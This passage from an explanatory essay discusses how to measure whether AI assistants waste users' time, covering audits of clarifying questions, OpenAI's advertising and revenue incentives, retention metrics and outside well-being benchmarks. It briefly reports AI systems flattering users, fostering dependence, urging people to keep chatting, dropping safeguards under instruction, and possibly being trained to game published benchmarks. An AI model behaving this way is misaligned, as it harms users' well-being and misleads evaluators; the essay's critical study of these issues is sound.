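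Withholding the assistant itself for a year would be a mistake, since METR found that many developers would no longer work without AI. The control group should get the same model as everyone else and differ only in keeping the old rules for asking. Otherwise the comparison would mostly measure improvements in the model. Keeping the old rules would still be hard to justify if they turned out to be harmful, so the company needs to decide in advance when it would end the experiment.

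A control group can show that the new rules made people worse off, but not which questions the assistant should have asked. To find those, reviewers can audit a random sample of the tasks in which it asked nothing. In the 100-task example, the selective assistant asked nothing in 70 tasks, 6 of which needed a check-in. An audit of half of those 70 tasks would find about 3 missed check-ins, which the evaluator would double to estimate 6. Since the assistant checked in on 24 tasks that needed it, its estimated recall is 24 ÷ 30 = 80%. Small audits are unreliable. Even if reviewers find no missed check-ins in 300 randomly chosen tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

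*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, contains a scheme that would suit such audits. An AI model classifies each response to an incomplete request according to whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The difference between the last two matters to users because a traveller gets a chance to correct the dates if the assistant writes "I have assumed May 12 to 15" before paying, but not if it books them silently.

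Reviewers have to read private conversations, and often the emails or files the assistant used. Companies can limit the intrusion by auditing only users who have agreed to it, or by having a model read the material and report only its labels. But volunteers may use the assistant for less sensitive tasks than other users do, and a model can overlook the same gaps as the assistant it is judging. Whoever chooses the sample should keep it secret from the team whose work it will assess.

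### What companies earn from users' time

A company that can collect these measures may still have little reason to use them. OpenAI is a useful example because it earns money in several ways. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in December, about 100 million of them paying subscribers, according to *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Subscriptions give a company mixed incentives. A subscriber pays the same for 20 messages a month as for 90, and each message uses computing power, so an assistant that gets a letter right in two messages is cheaper to run than one that takes more. But the company also needs people to renew, and it may worry that those who rarely open the app will cancel. When customers pay by usage instead, an agent that repeats its work can increase the bill.

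Advertising gives a company more reason to want long conversations. Suppose an ad follows every fifth message. The assistant that writes letters efficiently would show its user 4 ads a month, and the one that misreads requests would show 18. How advertisers pay can weaken this incentive. OpenAI lets advertisers pay by the view or by the click, or aim for purchases. By August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for an outcome such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A purchase doesn't require a long conversation, but a longer one still has more places for ads.

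Waiting time can earn money too. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture ads in October, and the first tests were to show them while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the format as bringing ads to the processing time between prompts. Minutes that count as a loss in attended time could therefore become ad space. There is no sign that OpenAI has slowed anything down for this purpose, but a team that sped up image generation would now also reduce the time people spend looking at ads.

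The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI shows ads only on its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, while Plus, Pro and Enterprise have none. Ads were bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August, and the whole company was bringing in about $50 billion a year three months later, so ads probably still make up only a few per cent of its revenue. But they appear on the plan that most people use. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, which would matter little to someone whose assistant finished tasks in few messages.

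### OpenAI's advertising principles

In January 2026, before it showed any ads, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. In the fifth, "Long-term value", OpenAI says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The other four cover the company's mission, the independence of answers from ads, the privacy of conversations, and users' control over their data.

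Later statements repeat most of these commitments but give less prominence to the one about time. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (February 2026) keeps the heading "Long-term value" but uses the space beneath it to discuss how relevant and useful ads can be. The August announcement of the $1 billion milestone restates the promises on labelling, independent answers, privacy and control, without mentioning time spent. OpenAI has not withdrawn its January promise about time, and both posts refer to its ads principles, but neither states the promise itself.

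*OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on December 3 that the company's most important metric would now be "time-discounted revenue". This is expected future revenue converted to its value today, so earlier revenue counts for more. Brockman called weekly users a proxy metric that needs a further step to become revenue, and asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it.

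This is hard to reconcile with putting users' experience ahead of revenue, though the memo concerns which projects to pursue and does not tell anyone to lengthen conversations. Parts of it give reasons not to. According to 凤凰网, Brockman wrote that using computing power more efficiently would leave more of it for earning revenue, and that OpenAI should resist pressures that get in the way of its mission. An assistant that needs fewer messages would help with efficiency. The greater risk for the measures in this section is probably that they are slow. A benefit that takes a year to appear loses value under such a metric, and the memo asks most projects to aim for about six months.

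Outside observers doubted OpenAI's pledge on time spent from the start. A January commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called it harder to maintain than the other pledges. The Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC offered a "cynic's take" on the fifth principle, in which OpenAI would optimise for retention, then purchases, then revenue per user. Both are predictions about motives, not evidence of what OpenAI has done. But CIPPIC's reading identifies a real gap, because a company can keep a promise about time spent while still trying to maximise return visits.

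### Return visits as a compromise

Return visits appeal to companies because they are easy to count and closely tied to revenue. They also have an advantage for users. A traveller who discovers at the airport that the assistant got the dates wrong may never report the mistake but may well use a different assistant next time. Over a long enough period, retention therefore reflects some of the repairs, misses and regrets that are hard to observe directly, without the company having to read anyone's email. For people who do clearly defined tasks and can easily switch to a competitor, retention probably does reward usefulness.

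Counting return visits also rewards dependence. In the trials of relationship-seeking models, people wanted to return to models that had no discernible benefit for them, and the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew had done well on return visits. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an essay reprinted by DT Next that optimising for daily users probably encourages flattery and can make people feel more dependent on AI for support. People may also come back because the assistant remembers their preferences and switching would be a nuisance, or because their employer chose it for them.

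Retention is also a poor measure of usefulness for rare tasks. If someone needs an assistant only for their annual tax return, a weekly count won't include them for the other 51 weeks. To raise that count, the company would have to give them a reason to come back that has nothing to do with tax.

A company could investigate when return visits fall, since something may be wrong, but it should not reward a rise without further evidence. Return visits pair naturally with the share of returning users who say they would like to use the assistant less. If both rise together, dependence is a more likely explanation than usefulness. The company could also separate visits to start a new task from visits to fix an old one, since both count as retention but only the first suggests satisfaction.

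### Outside tests

Users and regulators can't see a company's control groups or regret surveys, so they must rely on tests of the model itself. HumaneBench, from Building Humane Technology (a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, according to Built In), tests whether chatbots protect their users' well-being, including respect for their attention. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image, unhealthy attachment and strained relationships. Many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. But most became harmful when told to disregard users' well-being, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure.

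The default results are more relevant to attention. ForkLog reported that, even without special instructions, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours-long exchanges when they could have suggested a break. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The method is still useful because it separates what a model does by default from what a company could make it do with a line of instructions. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add such a line without retraining the model.

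The MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer project that tests models in realistic multi-turn conversations. These suit the problem better than single prompts because much of the pressure to stay builds up over a conversation. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, researchers run the tests instead of the companies that make the models, and anyone can trace a score back to the criteria and transcripts behind it. This makes the scores easier to challenge, but it also lets developers train on the published criteria. Evaluators could check whether a higher score carries over to situations the developers have not seen by also testing models on a secret set of conversations.

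Outside tests can detect a plea to stay or a teaser at the end of a reply, but not how long a person spent repairing a booking or how often they looked up from other work to check on an agent, because those things happen outside the conversation. An employer that buys an assistant for 5,000 people is better placed to find out. It could require the supplier to report attended time and later repair together, and run its own trial before renewing the contract. People who use a free, ad-supported assistant at home have no such leverage.
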